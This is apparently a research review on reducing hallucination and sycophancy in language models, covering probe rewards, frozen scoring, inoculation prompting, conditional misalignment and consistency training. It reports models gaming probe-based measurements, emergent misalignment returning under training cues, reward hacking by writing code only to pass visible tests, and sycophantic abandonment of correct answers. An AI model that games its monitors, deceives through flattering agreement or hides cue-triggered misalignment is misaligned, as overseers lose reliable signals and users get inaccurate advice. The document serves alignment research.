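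Suppose the medical assistant has written that a cold remedy contains no paracetamol, and the monitor flags the claim. Of four responses, one that makes a specific correction might earn a reward of 0.9, one that clearly retracts the claim 0.52, one that tries to correct it and fails 0.1, and one that keeps it 0. Training makes the first two more likely because their rewards are above the average of 0.38.

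Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,000 for the same number of checks. Asking Gemma to grade its own responses in words would be cheaper, but its activations were more informative than those grades. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations the monitor had caught, while choosing by Gemma's own grades resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more.

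### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% cut in hallucinations on 999 new prompts. They measured this with the whole system, in which the monitor keeps running after training and inserts each correction or retraction into the answer before the model continues. The counts below are averages over three runs.

| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the cut |
|---|---|---|
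| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after allowing for the mistakes that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from the changed weights. The reward applied only to responses to flagged claims, so the improvement in ordinary answers is a side effect. The trained model's answers still contained about 63 factual claims each, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

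The 35 points come from hallucinations that the model never writes. A corrected mistake no longer serves as the basis for later claims, and seeing corrections in its own answer seems to make the model more careful. Much of this effect needs no reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind the research, puts the effect at 24.9% for the untrained model with the same monitor. Adding the mistakes that the untrained model resolves in its responses brings its total to about 31%. Fine-tuning on the graded responses gave 39.4% in a single run, so reinforcement learning accounts for a real but smaller part of the headline figure.

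The last 13 points are a net figure. The responses resolve about 18 points' worth of hallucinations, but they also change some true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, which offsets about 5 of those points.

The 58% includes best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses. The procedure selects the most common action among them (keeping, retracting or correcting the claim), and the reward probe picks the best response of that kind. With a single response, the total would be about 57%. Sampling mainly improves quality, raising the share of caught hallucinations that the model corrects rather than retracts from 18% to 22%. It helps the untrained model much more, raising the share of caught hallucinations it resolves from 17% to 31%, so training has apparently already captured most of what the probes can offer.

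The monitor catches only 56% of hallucinations, and the model mishandles 42% of the ones caught. In about 3% of answers, a bad intervention disrupts the text. Partway through one answer about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model generated a false statement that it had no information about the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes would affect both. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

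A more serious problem for the medical assistant is that the trained model almost never keeps a true claim once the monitor flags it. About 15% of the monitor's flags are false alarms, and the untrained model kept the claim in 38% of these cases. The trained model gives up true claims because keeping a claim never earns a reward, while a readable and specific correction or retraction always does. An assistant trained this way would withdraw its correct warning about ibuprofen and warfarin whenever the monitor questioned it. To teach both objection rules, the training would have to include challenges to true claims and reward the assistant for keeping them. Prasad and colleagues would like to try the method on sycophancy next, and this change seems essential there.

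### Scoring with a frozen model

Training against an internal reading can make the reading less trustworthy, because a model may learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour. If the probe reads the model that is being trained, the model can do this by moving its activations while writing much the same text. Frozen scoring blocks that route. The reward for a text x is

r = probe(activations of the original model on x)

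and the new weights can affect r only by changing x. As Goodfire explains, training also never calculates how to adjust the weights so as to move the probe's output directly. The model has to find better-scoring text by trial and error.

In this case, the reward probes still worked on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose between 32 responses, running them on either the trained model's own activations or the frozen copy's. Either way, the chosen responses resolved about 55% of the caught hallucinations. Developers can therefore run one model after training instead of two. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

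Even with frozen scoring, the model can still write text that the probe scores incorrectly. If the correction probe gives high scores to confident sentences full of names and dates, training will produce more of them, whether or not they are true. The frozen copy is also limited to what the original model had learned. If the original model had never learned that a certain remedy contains paracetamol, its activations would contain little information that the probe could use.

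A student's 2026 course project at Stanford University illustrates the first of these problems. The student trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty when a second language model judged that the reasoning deferred to the user. The student also projected the model's activations onto a sycophancy vector, which gives a weighted sum like a probe's. In two runs, the judge's deference score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, while the projection rose by 0.29 and 0.22.

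The rise was only about a tenth of the projection's normal variation between answers. It came from the wording of the replies, not a hidden change in the weights, since the untrained model gave almost the same projection when it read the same replies. The vector came from instructions to please the user or to put accuracy first, so it may partly measure an agreeable tone, which a reply can have even when it rejects the user's answer.

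The student then added the projection to the penalty, measuring it with the original weights, as in frozen scoring. The projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score barely changed. Nearly three quarters of the fall came from the text alone, so the model had found wording that scored as less sycophantic under the frozen model without being clearly less deferential. This was a small experiment with one vector and one balance between the two penalties, and the projection dominated the reward, but it shows that freezing the scorer cannot fix a measurement that tracks the wrong thing.

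*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a method that reads the activations of the model being trained and adjusts its weights directly to lower the probe's output, a step that frozen scoring avoids. In experiments on harmful requests with a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the model kept complying. Updating the probe after every change to the model, using the model's current activations on the same labelled examples, did change behaviour. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, with no loss of general ability. A new probe trained afterwards could still tell honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly.

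Updating the probe keeps the reading informative, but a probe that detects a fault still doesn't specify what a good answer would be. In the experiments on harmful requests, the trained models almost never refused openly. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one offered a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled. After the honesty training, however, replies stayed coherent and relevant. Penalizing the medical assistant for giving way when a user objects could teach it to change the subject, so its reward should also require each reply to address the objection.

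## Tying an unwanted habit to the training context

Probes and rewards depend on labels that separate good replies from bad ones, and good labels can cost too much. Sometimes the only data developers have would teach a model both something useful and a bad habit. Suppose the medical assistant's developers have thousands of conversations in which users explain how they take their medicines and pharmacists reply. The users are all right, so every reply agrees with them and then explains the pharmacology well. A model fine-tuned on these replies would learn the pharmacology, but it might also learn to agree with everyone. Deleting the replies that agree would leave nothing to train on, and pharmacists would need a long time to write new conversations with mistaken users.

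Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted habit to the training prompts and leaves the training replies unchanged. Developers omit the request when people use the model, and the habit then appears less often than it would after ordinary training.

### How a request can prevent a habit

The method has five steps.

1. Name the habit and write several short instructions that ask for it.
2. Give each instruction to the model before fine-tuning, and keep one that brings out the habit often.
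3. Add that instruction to the training prompts, leaving the replies as they are.
4. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
5. Remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Two groups developed the method in parallel and gave their papers the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both traits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, still often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish, almost never in capitals.

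If an instruction already makes Spanish probable, changing the weights to favour Spanish raises the probability of the training replies only a little, while changing them to favour capitals still raises it a lot. Tan and colleagues describe the requested trait as less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turn this idea into a formula. Let D be how often the training replies show the habit, and R how often the model shows it before fine-tuning when the prompt requests it. Training under the request closes the gap between R and D, and a share k of that change carries over to prompts without the request:

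change without the request = k × (D − R)

Suppose the training replies agree with mistaken users 90% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the model agrees 10% of the time normally and 80% of the time when asked to. With k = 0.9, inoculated training raises normal agreement by 0.9 × (90 − 80) = 9 points, to 19%, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 90%. If the model already agreed every time it was asked to, the formula would predict a fall of 9 points, to 1%. In a small test on eight traits, including brevity and empathy, Wichers and colleagues found that k was close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

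The same formula applies to traits that developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both playful and empathetic, with a request for playfulness in the prompts. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn empathy either, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic already. The medical assistant has a similar problem if, in some of its training replies, it rightly changes its answer after a user gives a good reason. A general request to agree would make those changes less surprising too, and the assistant might learn less from them.

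The effect of an inoculation prompt depends on what its request means to the model. Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked after this training but not before.

### Arithmetic with a user who is always right

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct. They expanded an existing dataset to 1,000 examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 32 for 192 and 160. Each reply praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the steps. Every proposed answer is correct, so the data don't show whether the model should check the answer or simply agree.

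After training, they measured how often the model agreed with wrong answers and how often it solved the problems correctly when the user didn't propose an answer. They repeated each training run at least five times.

Most instructions that told the model the user was correct, or to behave as if the user were, reduced agreement with wrong answers. Agreement also fell on other kinds of problem. Most of these instructions slightly lowered accuracy on the divisor problems but raised it on one unfamiliar task. For comparison, the researchers trained a model without inoculation and warned it during testing that the user might be wrong. Even the best of seven such warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly.

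Instructions that asked for praise or gushing reduced the model's praise, but they mostly did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers, and some increased it. This fits the finding in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that agreement and praise are distinct behaviours. To reduce the medical assistant's unjustified agreement, the developers would have to request unjustified agreement specifically, because a request to be "sycophantic" might mainly affect how much it praises users.

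Small differences in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. Telling the model to say that the user was correct also worked poorly. One guess is that the weaker instructions may have affected what the model wrote more than what it took to be true. Wichers and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method can be brittle.

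### Choosing the request

According to the formula, the best request is the one that brings out the habit most strongly before fine-tuning, which developers can measure without training anything. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each instruction brought out the habit before fine-tuning with how well it worked as an inoculation prompt. The correlation was 0.57 for arithmetic sycophancy, 0.57 for code written only to pass the visible tests, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

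The rule is better at ruling out bad instructions than at finding the best one. In the sycophancy experiment, every instruction that failed to increase sycophancy beforehand also failed as inoculation, but three that increased it a lot still worked poorly. The rule didn't help choose an instruction for a Qwen model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, because none of the candidates brought out the habit.

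Models that refuse harmful requests cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused. The researchers generated ten rephrasings and kept the most effective, which asked the model to play a villainous advisor. Sycophancy may be easier to elicit, since few models would refuse to assume that a user is right.

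### Whether the habit is gone or hidden

If a model is rarely sycophantic without the request, it may never have learned the habit, or it may have learned it only for prompts that resemble the training prompts. In the second case, the habit could return when a user happens to write something similar.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found many cases of an unwanted habit tied to the training context. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The misalignment is conditional if it appears only when the prompt contains a cue from training.

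In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing class materials. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

Another experiment trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also used in the tests. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), seven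 of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation. Even the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many replies. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

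It also matters who wrote the training replies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the prompt restored after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training replies, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt. This fits the formula, because a model has less to learn from replies it would already give on request.

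Reasoning in the training replies helped as well. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the prompt restored was 18.4% after training on replies from a model that hadn't reasoned first, and 3.1% after training on replies that included their reasoning. Training on the same replies with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so much of the improvement came from other differences between the datasets.

These results matter for commercial models because Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. The company's researchers reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that conditional misalignment may be weaker in reinforcement learning, because the model reasons before answering and learns from its own replies, but their experiments didn't test this.

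The evidence on sycophancy is milder. When Wichers and colleagues told their arithmetic models to behave as if the user were correct, inoculated models were about as sycophantic as models trained without inoculation, so restoring the request removed the benefit but didn't make matters worse. The medical assistant still has a particular problem, because its inoculation prompt would state that the user is right. Users who object often write the same thing, such as "I'm sure I'm right about this", whereas few users tell an assistant that it is malicious.

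### Predicting which prompts bring it back

You can't always tell from reading a prompt whether it will act as a cue. Tan and colleagues had found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an explanation in the activations.

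They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil" prompt as inoculation. On the smaller model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. They then tried many other system prompts and recorded the activation h at the last token before each reply. The score of a system prompt t is

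score(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where μ is the average activation for the inoculated training examples, and cos is 1 when two activations point the same way. A high score means that the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training.

The rank correlation between this score and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. For a measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was greater in a second experiment, on models inoculated against capital letters. The correlations there were 0.90 and 0.92 for the activation score and −0.24 and −0.19 for similarity of meaning.

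Developers could use the score to search thousands of likely user messages for possible cues, then generate replies only for the highest-scoring ones. The study doesn't show that the similar activations cause the habit to return, and it didn't test sycophancy. A steering experiment could test causation by moving activations away from μ and checking whether the habit disappears.

### Showing good behaviour without the request

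If every training prompt contains the request, the model gets no examples of how to reply without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add such examples in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean replies that show the wanted behaviour without the bad habit. In the main experiments, these replies were 5% of the data, repeated until they filled 25% of the training positions. The other replies kept the inoculation prompt.

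The clean replies came with neutral prompts, irrelevant statements such as a fact about honey, requests for the opposite of the habit, or instructions to reject the inoculation prompt. One of the six experiments trained Mistral Small 3.2 on replies that combined a wanted self-introduction with unwanted sycophancy. In all six, the habit appeared less under ordinary prompts than it did after plain inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour.

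Mistakenly putting replies with the habit into the clean set made the habit noticeably more common, but mistakenly inoculating clean replies did little harm. The medical assistant's developers should therefore put a reply in the clean set only if they are confident that it keeps a correct answer or changes a wrong one for a good reason.

The habit still appeared on request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced it by replacing up to half of the bad replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the habit declined roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tied the habit to a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages.

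### Inoculating with an invented word

A more direct way to avoid accidental cues is to use a request that no user can write. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and gave it a meaning during midtraining, a stage between initial training and fine-tuning. The token marked a quarantine mode, and they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in this mode and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice in that mode.

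Outside the mode, the intervention reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on advice questions and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. Plain inoculation prompting did better on advice and about equally well on other subjects. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rates to 51% on advice and 37% on other subjects, even without the new token. The method did not work consistently on a smaller model, and increasing the documents to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse.

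In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) teach the word with less compute. They freeze the model and train only the new token's embedding, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the habit and one without. The token alone then serves as the inoculation prompt, alongside clean examples like those of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. The developers delete the token before releasing the model.

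This worked well against dangerous sports advice. When users typed the English request, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for one inoculated with the token. Restoring the token brought the habit back, so training had only suppressed it. An alternative called gradient routing, which deletes the parameters that learned from the bad examples, usually left less of the habit but could also remove traits developers wanted to keep. On Gemma, the wanted trait appeared in 13% of sports answers after gradient routing and 89% after training with the token.

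Africa and Holmes also repeated the arithmetic sycophancy experiment on newer models. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't make Gemma 4 sycophantic, so they report results only for Qwen and OLMo. The table shows how often these models agreed with a wrong answer.

| Training | Qwen, no request | Qwen, on request | OLMo, no request | OLMo, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 29.8% | 73.2% | 14.9% | 22.5% |
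| English request and clean examples | 17.7% | 50.3% | 14.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented word and clean examples | 27.4% | 61.5% | 18.1% | 26.7% |

The English request helped on Qwen but not on OLMo, where it increased agreement on request. The invented word barely helped on Qwen and slightly hurt on OLMo. Typed text could not reproduce the token's effect on the activations here either, but that made no difference, because the models agreed with wrong answers without any cue. Hiding the request prevents users from bringing a habit back, but it can't help when fine-tuning has already changed the model's normal behaviour.

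### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training works on the cue itself. It starts from a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which adds text that shouldn't change the answer, such as "I think it's (B)". Training then reduces the difference between what the model computes for the two:

loss = average of d(f(clean), f(wrapped))

Here f is the part of the computation that should match, and d measures the difference. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), f can be the reply, the residual stream, the activations inside the feed-forward layers or the attention pattern. To match replies, the researchers record the model's reply to the clean prompt, then fine-tune the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt. The other versions compare activations or attention on the tokens that both prompts share, so their feedback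 comes from inside the model.

For sycophancy, matching either attention or feed-forward activations worked better than matching replies. Gautam and colleagues measured how much a user's suggestion biased the model, on a scale where the original model scores 1. Averaged over five models, the score was 0.019 after matching attention and 0.19 after matching feed-forward activations. These internal methods also changed the model in a way that resembles steering. Copying one middle-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where only the trained model had resisted the user's wrong suggestion. However, none of the methods helped on another sycophancy benchmark, from Anthropic.

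Gautam and colleagues used the reply-matching version against conditional misalignment. They restored the inoculation prompt to inoculated models and trained them to reply as they did without it. Misalignment with the prompt restored fell to nearly zero on three models, and rephrased or indirect cues also lost most of their effect. Each test had only 40 answers, so a model that still gave misaligned answers 2% of the time would show none in almost half of such tests. Developers also have to know the cue to train against it. They know their own inoculation prompt, but they may not know about a cue that came in accidentally with the training data.

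Consistency can also preserve the wrong behaviour. Training Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after repeated rejection raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. The medical assistant could similarly learn to ignore evidence if its wrapped prompts included reasoned objections. Its developers should wrap questions only in objections that give no reasons. They should also use only questions the assistant already answers correctly without an objection, because otherwise training would teach it to defend its mistakes.

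## How sycophancy arises and how well steering reduces it

Consistency training nearly removed sycophancy on one test and had no effect on another. Mixed results like this are common because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, which can have different causes and need different remedies.

### Four behaviours under one name

The medical assistant could be sycophantic in at least four ways. It could agree with a user who says that antibiotics cure colds. It could correctly say that they don't, then give in when the user objects. It could name an antibiotic when a user asks which one is best for a cold, without saying that none of them cure colds. It could also praise a user's poor treatment plan.

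*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less accurate or its judgement less sound. All four replies meet these conditions. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement don't meet the third.

Training can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, researchers tested versions of three open models saved at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers to imitate), OLMo 3 dropped right answers under pressure 60.5% of the time, down from 78.4%. But its rate of social sycophancy, which covers emotional validation, evasive advice and acceptance of the user's framing, rose from 52.9% to 83.9%. Most of the models already accepted the user's framing before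 fine-tuning, while validation and evasiveness rose sharply during it.

### How a reward can amplify agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness.

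A public failure seemed to confirm this in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model, which critics said echoed users' sentiments regardless of accuracy or harm. OpenAI said training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is good evidence that such signals can make a deployed model worse, but it doesn't show how sycophantic the model already was.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward increases agreement with false beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the aim is to raise the reward r while staying close to the original model. The ideal result reweights every possible reply y:

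new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here β sets how hard training pushes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. Let agreeing replies have a reward of 1, correcting replies a reward of 0, and β be 1. The two shares become 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and dividing by their total gives 40% agreement. In general,

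change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting replies. Agreement rises only if m₁ is larger than m₀. When training pushes gently, this comes down to which kind of reply has the higher average reward. When it pushes hard, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough. If the original model never agrees, p(1 − p) is zero and nothing changes, so in this idealised account training amplifies a tendency that already exists.

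The difference in rewards comes from people's choices between agreeing and correcting replies. If the reward model can fit those choices exactly, agreeing replies have the higher average reward when the average log-odds of choosing them across all such pairs is positive. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, so the average is slightly negative, and correcting replies have the higher average reward even though people usually choose the agreeing reply in nine of the ten pairs.

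Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, even with the same reward model.

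They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, a penalty of log(m₁/m₀)/β on agreement with false beliefs. In the example the penalty is 1, which returns agreement to 20%. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty has the same general form, but the exact correction has not been tested in training.

### What the saved versions of three models show

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should jump at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at every training stage with three tests. The first counts the correct answers to maths and medical questions that a model drops after rebuttals. The second measures how often the model sides with a user's opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures social sycophancy. All scores are percentages.

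| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping right answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
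| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already scores at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase late in training was OLMo's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions. It came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which does not directly use human preferences.

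The researchers then projected the training data onto a sycophancy vector. On average, examples from fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning. This part of the evidence is weaker because high-scoring texts often used words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may partly measure a cheerful tone.

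These results are compatible with the formal argument, since a reward that favours correction on most prompts can leave the overall rate unchanged or lower it, and amplification requires some existing agreement. Human preferences may also have entered earlier than the table suggests, because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The three models are also small, and larger ones may differ.

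### Preference data that looks neutral

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the data contain no visible sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 by asking it questions it could answer, then challenging its answers. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

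The table shows a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage, likely because the tests put different amounts of pressure on the model. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "Are you sure?", while the other test escalated to justifications and citations, which already made the fine-tuned model change its answer most of the time. Both groups found that preference training slightly lowered Tülu 3's score, so the effect also depends on the data.

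Part of OLMo's preference data pairs an answer from a large Qwen model, marked as preferred, with one from a tiny Qwen model, marked as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to abandon a correct answer. A model trained on these pairs alone abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. They repeated the training with answers from 15 pairs of "teacher" models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the rates of the trained "student" models.

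Almost none of the training examples showed a user disputing a fact. The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. The formal argument can still describe the optimisation step, since the trained model behaves as if agreement under pressure had a higher reward. But that reward can't have come from labellers who liked agreement. The student seems to have picked up the difference between its teachers from many small traces in their writing.

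Filtering out the 60,000 pairs whose activations best matched the change in behaviour did not reduce sycophancy. Developers who generate preference data would do better to measure each teacher's sycophancy first and avoid pairing a sycophantic teacher's preferred answers with a much less sycophantic teacher's rejected ones.

### Stored profiles and signs of distress

A model's sycophancy also depends on the information it has about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people, averaging 90 queries per person. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and measured how often the models avoided saying the person was in the wrong.

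A short profile of the user, like those that chatbots store as memory, increased this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations raised agreement by 25%, but the profile didn't change it. Neither the profile nor the conversations had a significant effect on GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models. Some of the effect was unrelated to the user, since invented conversations also raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini.

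Emotional context can have a similar effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They first asked for an evaluation of "the narrator", then presented the same post as the user's own message. In one post, a juror pushed for a conviction while hiding that they knew the defendant. One model's response described this as highly unethical when the post was about a narrator, but its response was much gentler when the post came from the user.

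When the models addressed the user, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements they had made about the narrator. They rarely criticised a user whom they had not criticised as the narrator. Some of this difference may be ordinary conversational behaviour, because the prompt about the narrator requested an evaluation and the prompt from the user contained only the post.

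The effect of emotion doesn't have this problem, since Li, Menon and colleagues compared user-facing replies with and without information about the user's emotional state. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld judgement 17 to 25 percentage points more often when it had this information. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models, which often became non-committal instead of openly agreeing. A medical assistant that behaved this way would give a frightened user a vaguer warning about bleeding than it would give a calm user. A vector that only prevents explicit agreement could fail to prevent this.

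### Layers, sentences and heads

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how a user's opinion displaces a right answer inside a model. The researchers added statements such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed with these statements 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then measured which option Llama 3.1 8B would favour if it stopped at each layer.

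When the prompt didn't include the user's opinion, the model developed a preference for the right answer in its middle and later layers. When the prompt did include one, that preference never became strong, and the model began to favor the user's option at around layer 19 of 32. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and the activations for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. Unlike the frontier models that preferred credible sources in earlier experiments, these smaller models don't seem to take the user's claimed expertise into account, at least when they have to answer with a single letter.

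Models that reason before answering can commit to the user's view partway through. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń looked for the sentences responsible. For each sentence in a piece of reasoning, they generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it:

importance = share correct before the sentence − share correct after it

If 16 of the 20 earlier continuations reach the right answer but 4 of the 20 later ones do, the importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The researchers called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village a tsunami had destroyed suggested a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model favoured the right answer until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion.

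In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic reasoning traces contained a pivotal sentence, or anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Across four models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted anchors with only 55–68% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probing at the end of the anchor raised accuracy to 73–78%. The commitment to a sycophantic answer therefore mostly builds up during the reasoning, and a gate that reads only the user's message, as the medical assistant's might, could miss some of it. A second check during the reasoning could trigger steering or have the model rewrite the sentence.

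Researchers can also steer the attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information between tokens. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that the heads that best predict whether the model drops its answer attend mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology. A probe on Gemma 3's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering along the probe's direction hardly reduced sycophancy. The probe may have learned to recognise apologetic wording, which appears in the reply but doesn't cause the model to abandon its answer.

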